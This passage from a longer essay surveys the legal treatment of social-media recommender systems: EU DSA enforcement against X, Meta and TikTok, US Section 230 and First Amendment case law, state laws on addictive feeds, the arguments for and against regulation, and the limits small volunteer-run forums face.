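The European Commission alone enforces the systemic-risk duties, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. By early December 2026, the Commission had opened cases about recommender design at all three companies but had not made a final decision on that subject in any of them.

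| Company | Case about ranking | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Management of risks from its recommender systems | Under investigation |
| Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, including personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding, July 10, 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding, February 6, 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding, November 6, 2026 |

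A preliminary finding is closer to a charge than a verdict. The company can see the Commission's files and respond before any decision.

The November case against TikTok gives the most detail about how a ranker works. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* raises the concern that a user who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* adds that the Commission believes the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something.

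For example, suppose each video watched to the end adds one point to a topic's score, and pressing "not interested" subtracts ten. Someone who watches 20 videos about dieting and then presses the button still has a score of +10 for dieting, so the system will show them more dieting videos. If completed views didn't count, the score would be −10.

The Commission suggested, among other remedies, that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal. Viewing time is similar to the dwell time that Yahoo used as its reward. TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

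The earlier case against TikTok covers infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications as well as recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticises the company for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. In Reward Report terms, staff could have monitored these measures without including them in the reward.

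The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) sets out a similar case against Meta. The Commission wants the recommender to become "less engagement-oriented", as Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission finds Instagram and Facebook’s addictive design breaches DSA* puts it. Compliance with that seems hard to measure. Meta could halve the weight on predicted likes and double the weight on predicted survey answers, and still argue with the Commission about whether a survey answer is a form of engagement.

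A separate investigation into the visibility of political content on Meta's platforms is also continuing. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made a set of Meta's promises about appeals legally binding. These will let people who appeal against a moderation decision explain their case in writing and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Until then, they had no way to say on the form why they thought the decision was wrong.

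X is the only one of the three that the Commission has fined under the DSA. The €120 million fine, issued in December 2025, was for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data, not for the objective of its feed. Fabbri (2026) points out in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that X places paying subscribers' replies higher beneath other people's posts, and that the advantage grows with the price of the subscription. The order of replies therefore depends partly on payment, which would not be visible from votes or predicted reactions.

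In January 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it had extended its earlier investigation of X's recommender systems. The investigation now covers X's move to a recommender based on Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. The Commission's list of DSA cases, updated on July 24, 2026, includes an action plan it accepted from X that month but no preliminary finding about X's recommender.

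These cases proceed more slowly than the systems they concern change. The Commission opened its first proceedings against X in December 2023. Since then, X has changed its published weights, replaced its prediction models and released its code twice more. The Commission can be opaque too. Fabbri notes that it generally keeps its evidence secret, and that the public first read the decision against X because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

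### Liability under American law

American law has no equivalent of the DSA. The question there is usually whether someone can sue a platform over the effects of its ranking, and two protections make such suits difficult.

The first protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users write. If a comment is defamatory, the injured person can sue the commenter but generally not the site. Several courts have extended this protection to recommendations, reasoning that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 without settling whether the protection extends that far.

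In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered First Amendment challenges to Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate and rank posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards, much like a newspaper editor.

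The majority expressly left open the case of a feed that responds only to how users behave and has no content standards of its own. A ranker that optimises only dwell time looks like an example. Nobody at the company has decided that one comment deserves more readers than another, so the ranking is harder to describe as the company's opinion.

Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to rule against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok recommended to her. The court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect them, because it covers only information from somebody else. Her mother's lawsuit could therefore proceed. But in 2025 another appeals court held in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking.

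Where courts follow *Anderson*, platforms that present ranking as their own speech gain protection against regulation but may lose their immunity from lawsuits, while those that present it as a neutral response to users can claim the immunity but have a weaker free-speech defence. Adding a toxicity penalty to a dwell-time reward could increase a company's legal exposure, because it would make the ranking look more like an editorial judgement. The law could then discourage companies from improving a crude reward, which would be a poor result.

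New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for people under 18 unless a parent agrees. Both definitions depend on whether the platform uses information about the user to select posts. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but left individual platforms free to argue that their own feeds are protected speech.

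Like the DSA's option without profiling, these laws target personalisation, not the reward. A comment section that shows everyone the same order, by karma or by expected reading time, would probably fall outside them. Excluding it may be sensible if personalisation causes most of the harm, as the simulation of Reddit's politics forum suggested for news credibility. But a shared ranking can influence what people write just as easily as a personalised one, and the laws leave out that effect.

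Plaintiffs in trials over platform design have avoided Section 230 in another way, by challenging features instead of posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

Larger cases have ended in settlements. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by a majority of US states that it had designed addictive features for children and concealed its research on the harm, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The settlement exceeds the maximum EU fine for Meta, which the article estimates at just over €12 billion. In September, TikTok avoided a trial by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and restrict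 teenagers' use, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

Sums like these give companies a strong reason to reconsider their designs, but the lawsuits resolved little about ranking. They combined claims about recommendations, notifications, endless scrolling and what the companies knew about children, and nobody had to work out how much harm came from the order of the posts. Settlements also set no precedent for other courts.

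### Objections and the case for regulation

The free-expression objection is strongest when a regulator requires a ranker to optimise a different objective, rather than only asking what it optimises. An order to recommend fewer videos about sadness would limit some that encourage self-harm, but it would also affect people who describe recovering from depression and viewers who look for their company. A platform facing a large fine might demote the whole subject to be safe. Moderation models already make similar mistakes with dialect and in-jokes.

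Regulators can also have political motives. A government that can demand changes to a feed for the sake of "civic discourse" could use the same power against its critics. American officials describe the DSA as censorship and an attack on American companies. *Brussels Fines Musk's X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown* (Jahangir, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance accusing the EU of "attacking American companies over garbage". The charge of censorship fits the X decision badly, since the fine concerned misleading design and access to information, not the opinions on the platform. It is a stronger objection to open-ended demands about what a feed should promote.

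In *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission’s crosshairs over addictive design*, the law firm Slaughter and May raises the narrower objection that the DSA neither prohibits nor defines addictive design. It also argues that a demand for less engagement challenges the basic purpose of a recommender, which is to engage people with relevant material. The first point is fair, because companies need to know in advance what the law forbids. The second depends on engagement and relevance being the same thing, which many of the platforms' own staff have found to be untrue.

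The objection about innovation is partly about cost. Meta can afford a yearly audit, but one could seriously burden a new competitor, which is one reason the EU reserves the strictest rules for the largest services. Regulation could also prevent companies from improving a poor design. If the Commission banned viewing time as a signal, a company would have to stop using it even for a harmless purpose, such as detecting that people leave a page in disgust.

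The case for regulation rests on harms that the platform doesn't bear, such as abuse of people who never use it and the effect of a ranking on what everyone writes. Readers can't easily choose a better ranker, because they can't compare objectives they have never seen and switching platforms would mean leaving their friends behind.

Requiring platforms to disclose the reward, keep records and give researchers access is easier to defend than requiring them to adopt a particular objective. Experiments on alternative rankings have produced small or surprising effects, including more anxiety and depression when software hid toxic posts. A regulator that had required every platform to hide such posts could have made things worse. A platform subject to disclosure rules can still accurately describe a harmful system and leave it unchanged, but if researchers then show serious harm, a regulator or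 court has specific evidence to act on.

### Small forums and volunteer moderators

Much of this law is written for large companies with legal departments. The DSA exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover from the duties on complaints and recommender transparency, unless they become very large platforms. Its preamble also gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a minor feature that need not make the newspaper an online platform. It is debatable whether a forum as big as Der Standard's is a minor feature.

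Audience size determines which platforms face the strictest duties. Wikipedia is on the Commission's list with 151.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than X or TikTok, although volunteers write and edit it. Reddit, where volunteers also do most of the moderation, was not on the list in July 2026.

Reddit's moderators write their forum's rules, remove comments and can suggest a default sort order. They can switch on a "contest mode" that shuffles the comments and hides their scores. But they can't change Reddit's ranking formulas or inspect the systems that recommend their forum to strangers. If Reddit changed what it promotes, a small forum could fill with angry newcomers overnight, and its volunteer moderators would have to deal with them.

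In the United States, Section 230 protects the users of a service as well as its provider, so a volunteer moderator generally can't be sued for leaving up someone else's comment. If courts narrowed this immunity so that companies could be held liable for their recommendation systems, they would have to take care not to expose a person who pins a comment in a gardening forum to the same liability.

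Small forums would also struggle to test a learning ranker properly. Suppose readers stay for 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and the moderators want to detect a change of 5%, or 3 seconds. A common rule for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the change gives

visits per group = 16 × (100 / 3)² ≈ 17,800

A forum with 200 visits a day would need about six months to collect the roughly 36,000 visits required to compare two rankings, while Yahoo's system handled that many queries in a few seconds.

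A small forum can choose a ranking rule that its members understand. If the moderators announce that comments appear in order of net votes, with their own picks pinned on top, anyone can check this by looking at the page. Members who dislike the rule can tell the people who chose it. A neural network might find a better order, but on a forum that small nobody could tell whether it was better.
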